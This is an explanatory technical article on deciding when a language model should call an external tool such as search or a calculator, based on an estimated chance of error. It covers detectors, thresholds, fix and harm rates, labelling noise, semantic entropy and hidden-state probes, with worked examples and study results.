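# Using a model's estimated chance of error to decide when to call an external tool

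## How an error estimate decides whether a tool is called

A large language model can answer a question from what it learned in training, or it can be set up to call an external tool such as a search engine, a calculator or a database. The model reads the text the tool returns along with the question, which often improves the answer but sometimes makes it worse. Each call also takes time and may cost money. A common approach is to estimate, for each question, the chance that the model's own answer is wrong, and to call the tool only when that chance is high enough.

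Besides the model and the tool, such a system has a detector, a threshold and a gate. The detector is anything that takes a question, and perhaps a draft answer or the model's internal state, and returns a score for how likely the model's answer is to be wrong. The gate calls the tool when this score is above a cut-off, the threshold. Ideally the score is an error probability, *p*, so a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the answer without the tool is wrong. Raw scores are seldom accurate probabilities until they are adjusted, which is called calibration.

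Suppose a user asks for 4,817 × 362 and the model has a calculator available. The model drafts 1,743,654. The detector finds that the model gave low probability to some of those digits, and estimates the chance of error at *p* = 0.40. This is above the threshold of 0.20, so the gate calls the calculator. The model enters the expression, and the user gets the calculator's result, 1,743,754, which differs from the draft in one digit. Had the detector returned 0.05, the user would have received the incorrect draft. The user could also have received a wrong answer from the calculator if the model had entered 326 instead of 362.

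### When the gate acts

A gate can act before the model writes anything, while it is reasoning, or after it has drafted an answer. This timing determines how much information the detector has and how much computation the system has already used.

Before the model answers, the detector has only the question to work with. For the multiplication above, it could count the digits. For factual questions, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used the number of monthly Wikipedia page views for the person or thing the question is about. Its system looked up a Wikipedia paragraph when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold and otherwise let the model answer from memory. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) instead prompted the model to say whether it could answer the question, then measured the probability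 of "Yes" at several of the model's internal layers without letting it generate a word. On school mathematics problems, this took 0.3 seconds per question, compared with 10 to 180 seconds for scores that need a finished answer.

The saving is large, but the early score is only a weak signal of error. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The early score reached 0.67 on those problems, and the slower scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, so waiting for the answer helped little in this test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge, though, that early detection generally lags behind methods that use the answer.

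Checking a model's confidence as it writes can reveal gaps in its knowledge that the question alone does not. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) had the model draft its next sentence and checked the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). If any token's probability fell below a set threshold, the system searched for relevant documents and the model rewrote the sentence using them. With a threshold of 0 the system never searches, and with a threshold of 1 it searches at every sentence.

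Models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering need their uncertainty checked less often than after every sentence. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) checks it at the end of each logical step. In one example, the model had to name the director of the film that won Best Picture in the year the Berlin Wall fell. It stated with low uncertainty that the Wall fell in 1989, so it continued without searching. Its uncertainty rose at the next claim, that *Driving Miss Daisy* won that year, which triggered a search. A second search supplied the director. A system that searches after every sentence searched four times for the same question.

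Much of the benefit in these experiments came from the timing of searches. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts, the gated system scored 71.2 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The score fell to 62.7 when searches occurred at random steps, with the same average of 1.8 per question. In many of the cases where retrieval hurt, Guo and colleagues found that the retrieved text arrived while the model was still exploring strategies, or contradicted reasoning that was already sound.

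The third possibility is to wait for a complete draft before deciding, as in the multiplication example. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2024), in *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent*, did this with an uncertainty score computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They took a small sample of questions that the model had answered correctly and set the threshold so that 90% of those answers would fall below it. Drafts below the threshold were returned unchanged, and drafts above it triggered a Wikipedia lookup. Waiting for a draft lets the system base its decision on the actual answer, but it has to generate the whole draft even when it then discards it.

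### Why neither fixed policy is best

The simplest designs either never call the tool or always call it, so they need no error detector. Never calling it leaves every error in place. One drawback of always calling it is the added time. On MuSiQue, Guo and colleagues measured 12.4 seconds per question with no retrieval, 18.7 seconds with a search after every sentence, and 14.1 seconds when their gate decided whether to search.

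Calling a tool can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Mallen and colleagues tested GPT-3 on about 14,000 factual questions, many on obscure subjects, with and without a retrieved paragraph. The model was right both times on 24% of the questions and wrong both times on 49%. Retrieval turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% and a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. The fix rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that the tool turns into right ones, here 17 out of 66, or about 26%. The harm rate, *h*, is the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones, here 10 out of 34, or about 29%. Always retrieving still produced more right answers than never retrieving, because without retrieval the model had about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Retrieval spoiled right answers because the model followed the retrieved paragraph, which contained the correct answer in only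 14% of those cases, compared with 42% overall.

Tools still make some answers worse, even with models newer than GPT-3 and tools less crude than a single paragraph of text. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models describe 500 people, places and things taken from real chat logs, with and without web search, and scored each description for factual accuracy. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, search improved 44% of the descriptions that had been poor or middling without it and degraded 32% of those that had been good. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 averaged 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it searched every time. Taking the better of the two results for each item gives 0.94, with searches on only 39% of items. Part of that gap must be luck, since GPT-5.5 ran with random sampling and the better of two random attempts will beat either one on average. But search still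 helped some descriptions and harmed others, and these effects largely cancelled out in the averages.

*ToolGate* (2026) also found that individual calls helped agents that handle images and text only slightly more often than they hurt. It compared the answer an agent would give immediately before each call with the one it would give immediately after. Of all calls, 11.8% changed a wrong answer to a right one, and 9.9% changed a right answer to a wrong one. In mathematics, *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding retrieved text to every problem often lowered performance.

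A gate is worthwhile because a tool helps on some questions and hurts on others. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that tools helped most where the model was uncertain and often hurt where it could already answer reliably. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, a 2023 ChatGPT model answered 500 questions that each draw on several Wikipedia passages, and got 34.8% exactly right by reasoning alone. An agent that used the tool on every question got 32.0% with 2,114 calls. The gated system got 38.2% with 403 calls, and took 3 seconds a question instead of 12. Some of the agent's deficit came from runs that never reached an answer. When those runs fell back on the model's unaided answer, the agent scored 35.4%, still below the gated system. A majority vote over several sampled answers, with no tool, scored 39.4%, so the experiment is better evidence against calling the tool on every question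 than for using the tool at all.

### An example with 1,000 questions

As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector sorts 1,000 questions into three bands by estimated risk of error, and we know what the model would answer with and without the tool.

| Band | Questions | Wrong without the tool | Wrong answers the tool fixes | Right answers the tool spoils | Right without the tool | Right with the tool |
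|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (low risk) | 500 | 30 (6%) | 18 | 33 | 470 | 455 |
| B (medium risk) | 300 | 90 (30%) | 54 | 15 | 210 | 249 |
| C (high risk) | 200 | 180 (90%) | 108 | 2 | 20 | 126 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 180 | 50 | 700 | 830 |

The fix rate is 60% in every band and the harm rate is about 7% overall, so calling the tool on everything raises the number of right answers from 700 to 830. But band A has only 30 errors to fix and 470 right answers to put at risk, so calling the tool there loses 15 more right answers than it gains. Calling it only on bands B and C gives 845 right answers and takes 500 calls instead of 1,000. Any threshold between 6% and 30% produces this policy.

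The 200 calls in band C add 106 right answers, about one for every two calls, while the 300 calls in band B add 39, about one for every eight. If a call costs more than about an eighth of what a right answer is worth, the model should not call the tool in band B either. The best threshold therefore depends on the cost of a call and the tool's own errors as well as on *p*.

The example assumes the same fix rate in every band, but a real tool's fix rate may vary, because a question can be too hard for the model even with the tool. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that one model, Qwen3-8B, gained the most on questions it got right in 20% to 40% of attempts without tools, not on those it almost never got right.

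### Misses, false alarms, coverage and deferral

A gate can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a wrong answer that the gate lets through without calling the tool. A false alarm is a tool call on a question that the model would have answered correctly. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers itself. The four policies in the example compare as follows.

| Policy | Calls | Coverage | Misses | False alarms | Right answers |
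|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0 | 100% | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| Call on C | 200 | 80% | 120 | 20 | 806 |
| Call on B and C | 500 | 50% | 30 | 230 | 845 |
| Always call | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 700 | 830 |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and the two do different amounts of harm. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe the choice as one between a call that is wasted or adds noise and a confident wrong answer. Most false alarms only waste a call; the tool spoils the answer in 17 of the 230 in the third row. Not every miss loses a correct answer either, since the tool would have fixed only 18 of the 30. False alarms are common in practice. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, found that most tool calls were for questions that a version without tools already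 answered correctly.

Coverage is a term from selective prediction, in which a system answers only when the estimated risk is low enough and otherwise declines. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define coverage as the probability that the system answers, and pair it with the error rate on the questions it answers. They also show how to choose a threshold that keeps that error rate under a chosen limit with high probability.

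A gate defers the questions it holds back, passing them to a tool that may also be wrong, so limiting the model's own errors does not limit the whole system's errors. In the example, calling the tool on B and C leaves the model with 500 questions, of which it gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 6%. The tool gets 125 of the 500 deferred questions wrong, an error rate of 25%. The user therefore sees 155 errors in 1,000 answers.

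### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a machine that may decline to answer is much older than language models. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trace this "reject option" to work by Chow in 1957 and credit El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with the modern formulation, in which a separate function decides whether to use a predictor's output. Research on learning to defer then had the model hand the case to another decision-maker instead of refusing. Lin and colleagues cite Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for this work.

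Researchers took up the question again for language models as adaptive retrieval, the problem of deciding when to look something up. This work includes the page-view rule of Mallen and colleagues and the token-probability trigger of Jiang and colleagues. Later systems based the decision on agreement between several answers or on the model's internal states. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) traces this work through to models that learn a search policy by reinforcement learning, in which they are rewarded for good results. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a shift from using uncertainty estimates to grade finished answers to using them to steer a system while it runs. They also point out that most of these methods decide whether to call a tool but cannot handle errors in what the tool returns.

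## Labelling errors and measuring whether the tool helps

To build a detector, developers need a set of questions for which they already know whether the model's own answer is right. To set a threshold, they also need to know what the tool does to those answers. They can get both by running the model on the same questions with and without the tool and scoring every answer. Each question then has one of four outcomes. In the example of 1,000 questions, these are:

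| | Right with the tool | Wrong with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Wrong without the tool | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The totals of 700 and 830 right answers are not enough to work out how much a gate could help. If the tool fixed 130 answers and spoiled none, a gate could only save calls. If it fixed all 300 wrong answers and spoiled 170 right ones, the totals would be the same, but a perfect gate would get every question right.

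### Need and benefit

There is a need for the tool when the model's answer without it is wrong or not good enough, which is true of 300 questions in the example. The tool's benefit is the score with it minus the score without it. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the benefit is +1 for 180 questions, −1 for 50 and 0 for the other 770, so the average benefit is 0.13.

The need for a tool limits how much it can help. If an answer scores *s* out of 1 without the tool, the tool can add at most 1 − *s*, so calling it on a perfect answer can only waste the call or lower the score. A wrong answer could gain a full point, but the tool may not correct it, as with the 120 questions that stay wrong. Wu and colleagues, who distinguish need from benefit, found an extreme case when they asked models to square numbers of up to 40 digits. The small model Llama 3.2 3B scored 0% without a calculator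 and still scored 0% with one, because it often failed to use it properly. The same calculator raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 11% to 100%.

Whether a model needs a tool depends only on the model and the question, but the tool's benefit also depends on what it returns and how the model uses it. This makes need easier to predict than benefit, as Wu and colleagues found when they trained predictors of both.

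### What paired runs show

Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. They ran each model once with only the question and once with a required tool call, for which the model normally wrote the search query or calculator expression itself. The search tool returned up to five Google results, each with a title, a snippet and a link.

The three search tasks were the 500 descriptions mentioned earlier, 500 factual questions from real users, and 314 short questions from a tool-use benchmark. The three calculator tasks were 1,319 word problems with large numbers, 1,000 chains of multiplications, and 1,000 squares of long numbers.

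The scoring varied with the task. For arithmetic, the final number had to match the correct one, regardless of formatting. For the 314 short questions, a language model compared each answer with a reference answer. For the descriptions and the users' questions, GPT-4o split each response into separate claims and checked them on the web. The score was the share of claims that were correct. A response with no checkable claims scored zero, so a refusal to answer counted as needing the tool.

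Search improved 44% of GPT-OSS-120B's weaker descriptions and degraded 32% of its good ones. Wu and colleagues counted a change when a score moved between the low (up to 0.1), middling (0.1 to 0.9) and high (above 0.9) groups. The 350 descriptions that scored low or middling without search counted as needing it. Across all 500, search moved 154 (31%) into a higher group and 56 (11%) into a lower one, and left 290 (58%) in the same group. These shares depend on the cutoffs, so a drop from 0.91 to 0.89 would count as harm even though a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 would count as no change.

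One search made the answer worse because the name was ambiguous. When asked about "Sky Blue" without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and scored 1. The search results were about a women's team in New Jersey and Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. With those results, the model wrote about football instead and scored 0.58.

### When the tool is right and the answer is wrong

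A tool can also do harm when its result is correct and relevant. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question about the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. The answer is 98,770, which is also the number of ways to choose 3 things from 85, and the correct option accepted both forms. The model gave this option a probability of 0.99 before using a tool. It then ran Python, which returned 98,770 for both expressions. But the model switched to an option that gave only the number, on the grounds that a single value was more direct, and gave this wrong option a probability of 0.99.

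The label has to come from the model's final answer, because anyone who checked only Python's output would have counted this call as a success. Human reviewers found the same kind of error, misinterpreting correct evidence, in 15% of 240 wrong answers that three models had given after using a tool. More often, the models absorbed contradictory evidence (35%) or treated irrelevant evidence as support (25%).

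Zhao and colleagues also found that tool calls did most of their harm when the model already favoured the right answer. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, they compared the probability of the right answer before a tool call with its average probability after the call in similar cases. In the group with higher starting probabilities, 15.2% of calls turned a right answer into a wrong one, against 0.5% elsewhere. Some of this gap is inevitable, because a model can only lose a right answer that it already has. To allow for this, they kept the starting probabilities and shuffled the changes among cases. In the same group, the probability of the right answer fell from above 50% to below 50% in 15.3% of real cases and 6.1% of shuffled ones. When they shuffled only among cases of similar difficulty from the same dataset, the shuffled rate rose to 10.2%, leaving a smaller but still clear excess in the real cases.

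The harm rate can therefore differ between easy and hard questions, and measuring it separately for each takes a lot of data. In the example, band C contains only 20 right answers, and using the tool changes 2 of them to wrong ones. That is a harm rate of 10%, but with so few answers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%.

### One run or several

Many systems sample their answers with some randomness, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. This can make a tool seem to do far more than it does. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and the tool has no effect. Between one run without the tool and one with it, 21% of answers would change from wrong to right and 21% from right to wrong. The fix rate would appear to be 70% and the harm rate 30%, purely by chance.

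The luck averages out in the overall error rate and the net benefit, but not in the fix and harm rates. A second run without the tool shows how large the problem is, since only chance can explain differences between two runs under the same conditions. Wu and colleagues largely avoided this problem for the open models by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0. GPT-5.5 did not offer that setting.

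Repeated runs also give a more informative label than right or wrong. If the model fails in 3 runs out of 10, the natural estimate of *p*, the chance that a single sampled answer is wrong, is 0.3. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which labels a question as needing the tool if the model fails in any of ten runs. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time would have about a 40% chance of getting that label. This rule may suit a system in which errors are very serious, but it would exaggerate *p* in most others.

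Ten runs on each of 1,000 questions take about as much compute as one run on each of 10,000. The larger set of questions is probably better for training a detector, because the detector has to work on questions it has not seen. Repeated runs are more useful for measuring fix and harm rates.

### How strict "correct" should be

Many question sets have short reference answers, which leave it unclear how to score extra detail in a model's answer. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the reference is "Canberra". A model might add that parliament moved there in 1927, which is true but not in the reference. A scorer who accepts only what the reference supports will mark this answer wrong.

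Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much the grading prompt affects labelling errors. Three small open models answered 300 questions each, and a human annotator judged 499 of the 900 answers to be factually correct. GPT-5.4 marked 381 of those 499 as wrong when the prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer. It marked only 76 as wrong when the prompt objected only to contradictions and false specific claims. However, it missed 47 of the 401 wrong answers with the second prompt, compared with 4 with the first.

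A more capable judge does not reliably solve the problem. With the first prompt, the smaller GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected fewer correct answers (255) than GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly rejected 84. A detector trained on labels like GPT-5.4's will learn to flag correct answers that contain extra detail, and the gate will call the tool on them.

Valjakka and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it contained any false detail, even when its main point was right. This is sensible where users rely on the details, but too strict for a quiz.

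Labelling also needs a rule for answers of "I don't know". *CHORD* (2026), which presents a method for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false statements), uses a judge to sort answers into correct, hallucination and abstention, and then groups abstentions with correct answers. This makes sense for catching false statements, but for a gate, abstentions should count as errors, because a user who gets "I don't know" still has no answer and the tool might supply one.

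### Exact match or a model as judge

Exact match, which accepts an answer only if its text is the same as the reference, works for numbers once the formatting is standardised. It works badly for sentences, since "It was Jane Austen" does not match "Jane Austen". Measures of word overlap allow more variation in wording but need a cut-off. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) compared several scoring methods with human labels for 450 answers and found that language-model judges agreed with people best. The labels from many overlap measures changed substantially with the cut-off and the length of the answer.

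Answer length is a particular danger because it can affect both the scorer and the detector. If the scorer tends to mark long answers as wrong and the detector tends to give them high risk scores, the detector will look accurate even when those answers are right.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% used automatic scoring, but only 23% of those compared it with human judgement. In the paper's experiments, people labelled the answers of four small models, and exact match was among the worst scoring methods on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

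Bad scoring can reverse a comparison between detectors. On TriviaQA answers from the model Qwen2.5-7B, the best of seven detectors had an AUROC of 0.82 with human labels, and the worst had 0.67. With labels from the poorest scorers, that best detector averaged about 0.71 and the worst about 0.96. Good scorers distorted the results much less, but still lowered the best detector's AUROC by 0.08. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend computing a detector's results with both human and automatic labels on a small sample, because you can't tell from a scorer's overall accuracy which detectors will look better than they are.

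Wu and colleagues asked three people whether they agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on the claims in 100 responses. The annotators agreed with 92% to nearly 100% of the verdicts. But two of them agreed with almost everything, and the third's objections matched theirs about as often as expected by chance, so Wu and colleagues treat this as a limited check. A stronger test would have people label the claims without seeing the model's verdicts.

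Longer answers are harder to score by any method. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found automatic scores adequate for short answers in a small comparison with human judgments, but much less dependable for long ones. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that judges' verdicts can also change from one run to the next, and that most earlier work ignored this.

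### What label noise does to a detector

Some wrong labels will remain, and their effect depends on what the developers use the labels for. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find unsupported statements in answers based on supplied documents, and found that wrong labels lowered its score only modestly. They measured it by F1, which here combines the share of flagged answers that are faulty with the share of faulty answers that the detector flags. The detector scored 0.663 when trained on human labels and 0.643 when trained on labels from a language-model judge that was right 74.9% of the time. With 15% of labels wrong in other ways, it scored between 0.631 and 0.638.

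Noisy test labels did more damage. One of the other detectors, a language model with a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 0.692 against human labels but 0.929 against labels from the language-model judge. The detector and the judge worked in similar ways and made similar mistakes, so the judge's labels inflated the detector's score. Developers with a limited budget for human labels should therefore spend it on the test set first.

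Some detectors hardly depend on labels. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a score based on the model's uncertainty about each token. The score's AUROC barely changed when half of its calibration labels were flipped at random. But a version that used no labels performed about as well, so bad labels could do little harm to this score. Random flips are also a mild test, because real judges make systematic mistakes.

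Label noise distorts the estimated probabilities even when it leaves the ranking of questions intact. Suppose a judge marks 10% of right answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes. Band A in the example, which has 30 real errors in 500 answers, would appear to have 77, so its measured error rate would rise from 6% to 15.4%. Band C's would rise only from 90% to 91%. With a threshold of 10%, the gate would call the tool on all of band A, making 500 extra calls and ending with 15 fewer right answers.

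### Why labels expire

Labels describe one model's performance, so developers cannot safely reuse them for another. Cheng and colleagues gave the same 4,000 arithmetic problems to several models and found that Qwen3-8B needed the tool on 14% of them and Llama-3.2-3B on 52%. A tool can also help one model and hurt another. On the 314 short questions used by Wu and colleagues, search raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 38% to 76% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 65% to 57%. A gate built from GPT-OSS-120B's results would make GPT-5.5 search on many questions that it could answer better alone.

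For the same reason, a new version of the model requires new labels, and a change to its instructions or temperature can too. If only the tool changes, the need labels remain valid and developers have to repeat only the run with the tool. Swapping one search engine for another may matter little. Wu and colleagues repeated the description task with three other search services and got consistent results. Some labels go out of date because the facts change, even when the system stays the same. For example, a model that correctly named a country's president last year may be wrong after an election.

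## Building the detector

The simplest detectors need no training. They use the probabilities of the model's words, several of its answers to the same question, or its statement of how sure it is. Developers train others on labelled examples to recognise when the model is likely to be wrong. Even an untrained detector requires some labelled questions, so that developers can check that it works and choose a threshold.

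### Token probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks a token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it picked gives the probability of the whole answer. Suppose the model writes 1,743,654, its wrong draft for 4,817 × 362, as three tokens with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. The product is about 0.60, and subtracting it from 1 gives an error score of 0.40, as in the earlier example.

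The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. If each token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.95, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.36, even if the model was unsure only about the wording. Developers therefore often average over the tokens. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses an average because harder coding problems need longer answers, so a total would partly measure length.

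Averaging can hide a single doubtful token, though. The three tokens above have a geometric mean probability of 0.84. If the model puts the number in a sentence with 17 other tokens at 0.99 each, the mean rises to 0.97, although the number is no more reliable. Scoring only the tokens that carry the answer is usually better.

Token entropy also accounts for the tokens the model did not pick. It is −Σ *q* ln *q*, measured in nats, where *q* is the probability of each possible next token. If the model gives 0.70 to "654" and 0.30 to "754", the entropy is 0.61 nats. If 30 alternatives share that 0.30 equally, it is 1.63 nats. The chosen token has the same probability in both cases, but in the second the model has no clear runner-up.

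Token probabilities are good enough to make a gate useful, but far from ideal. *TAPS* (Taktasheva and Dalton, 2025) had models turn requests and stored user preferences into calls to software services. The tool was a tagger that marked up the preferences to make them easier to use. The best of three scores was 1 minus the probability of the model's most likely output, which had a correlation of about −0.45 with output quality. The gap between the two most likely outputs predicted quality much less well.

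GPT-4o got 56.3% of requests exactly right without the tagger and 55.5% when it used the tagger every time. With the gate, it got 58.6% right and made less than half as many tagger calls as when it used the tagger every time. Picking the better result for every request would have given 65.9%, so the gate achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over not using the tagger.

### Agreement between sampled answers

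Token probabilities combine doubt about the facts with doubt about how to phrase them. A model may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" while being certain of the city. One solution is to sample several answers to the same question and see whether they agree. When the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, a program can count matches.

When answers are sentences, the detector needs a way to tell which ones mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. An answer joined a group if it and the group's first answer implied each other, given the question. Otherwise it started a new group. GPT-3.5 made these judgements.

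Semantic entropy is then the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the calculation is:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

The semantic entropy is 0 if all ten agree and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if all ten differ. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. The 7, 2 and 1 split would score 0.35.

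This version only counts answers, so it works with any model that returns text. The original version weights each answer by its probability. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that those probabilities can be highly sensitive to small changes in the model. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting performed about as well, so there is little reason to prefer the weighted version for deciding when to call a tool.

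Across five question sets and six open models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers. Entropy calculated only from the probabilities of the wordings, ignoring their meaning, reached 0.69. The models were from 2023, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

Semantic entropy can be a misleading guide to whether a particular answer is right. Ten sampled answers that split 5 and 5 have an entropy of 0.69, lower than the 0.80 for a 7, 2 and 1 split, even though the most common answer has less support. The score is also the same whether the user receives the answer that came up seven times or the one that came up once. When there is already a draft answer, the share of samples that agree with it may be more useful.

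Mistakes in grouping the answers can also distort the uncertainty estimate. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The method put these in separate groups, so it overestimated the model's uncertainty when there was hardly any.

A more serious problem is that ten agreeing answers can all be wrong. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may say so ten times, and the semantic entropy will be 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for confabulations, their term for errors that vary from one sample to the next. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method will not catch consistent mistakes. A gate based on semantic entropy will therefore let these errors through at any threshold above zero.

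Ten samples can also agree by luck. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance that all ten samples will contain it.

A model's samples can also vary because a question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues measured the entropy of 200 samples per question. On programming problems, entropy became a worse guide to errors as models got larger, because larger models often wrote a variety of correct programs.

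Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Ten answers take about ten times as much generation as one, and grouping them takes from 9 comparisons, if they all agree, to 45, if they all differ. That may be worthwhile before a slow or costly call, but running a calculator takes much less time than deciding whether to use it this way.

### Asking the model

A third kind of untrained score comes from asking the model how sure it is, which can be done before it answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses a prompt that asks whether the model knows the answer and tells it to reply only "Yes" or "No". Other prompts ask for a percentage.

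Alternatively, the model can check a draft. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question and one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "True", which they called P(True), as the score. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. For short answers, showing the model five sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

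Some models judge their own answers much better than others. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether their answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were correct. The probability of "yes" predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.58 for Llama3-70B, 0.64 for Phi-3-mini and 0.86 for Qwen3-32B. Developers therefore can't assume a method that works for one model will work for another. They can also train a model to state its uncertainty better, but that means changing the model itself.

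### Training a probe

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called the token's activations or hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, each list contains 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and estimates the chance that the model's answer is wrong.

To train a detector, developers first run the model on their labelled questions and save the hidden states. The model computes these anyway, so the main extra requirement is storage. Saving one token position at all 32 layers for 1,000 questions takes about 260 megabytes.

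Developers then choose which token position and layer the probe reads. The position determines when the score becomes available. The hidden state at the last token of the question exists before the model writes anything, while the one at the last token of the answer also reflects what the model has written. To choose the layer, developers commonly train a probe on each one and keep the probe that does best on a validation set, a set of labelled questions reserved for such choices. The final test needs different questions because, if there are 32 layers, the best of the 32 validation scores will be partly due to luck.

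The exact token position the detector reads may not matter much. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, tried ten ways of summarising the last layer's hidden states to detect wrong tool calls by Qwen-7B. These ranged from using a single token to combining averages and extremes over the whole text, and all ten had an AUROC between 0.716 and 0.721.

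The simplest classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and converts the total *z* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the probe's weights so that *p* tends to be high for wrong answers and low for right ones. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights and a constant, so with only 1,000 training examples it could fit the labels perfectly even if they were random. Developers therefore penalise large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual examples.

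A small neural network can capture more complicated patterns, but it is also more likely to memorise its training examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, Healy and colleagues trained a network with about 2 million weights on roughly 1,450 examples. To limit memorising, they switched off a random 10% of its hidden units at each training step and stopped training once the validation results no longer improved.

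Finally, the test should include whole tasks left out of the probe's training data. Suppose a model gets most arithmetic questions wrong and most geography questions right. A probe could do well on a random mix of these questions just by recognising arithmetic, but be useless for history questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained a logistic regression on final hidden states and found that it did worse when the training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

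*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained probes to predict whether a question would have high or low semantic entropy, rather than whether the model's answer would be right. Developers have to sample several answers to each training question, but they don't have to label them as right or wrong. After training, the probe needs only a hidden state, which can come from before the model starts to answer. This avoids most of the computation that semantic entropy requires, but the probe can still miss errors that the model makes consistently, because those questions have low semantic entropy in the training data.

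### Predicting whether the model can answer

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic built an early and influential version of the trained detector. They trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right and 10 were wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an extra output at the last token of the question and trained the whole model to predict these labels.

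One version trained on trivia alone, and another trained on trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word in a story, and writing Python functions. Neither version trained on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table also gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

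| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Missing word | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
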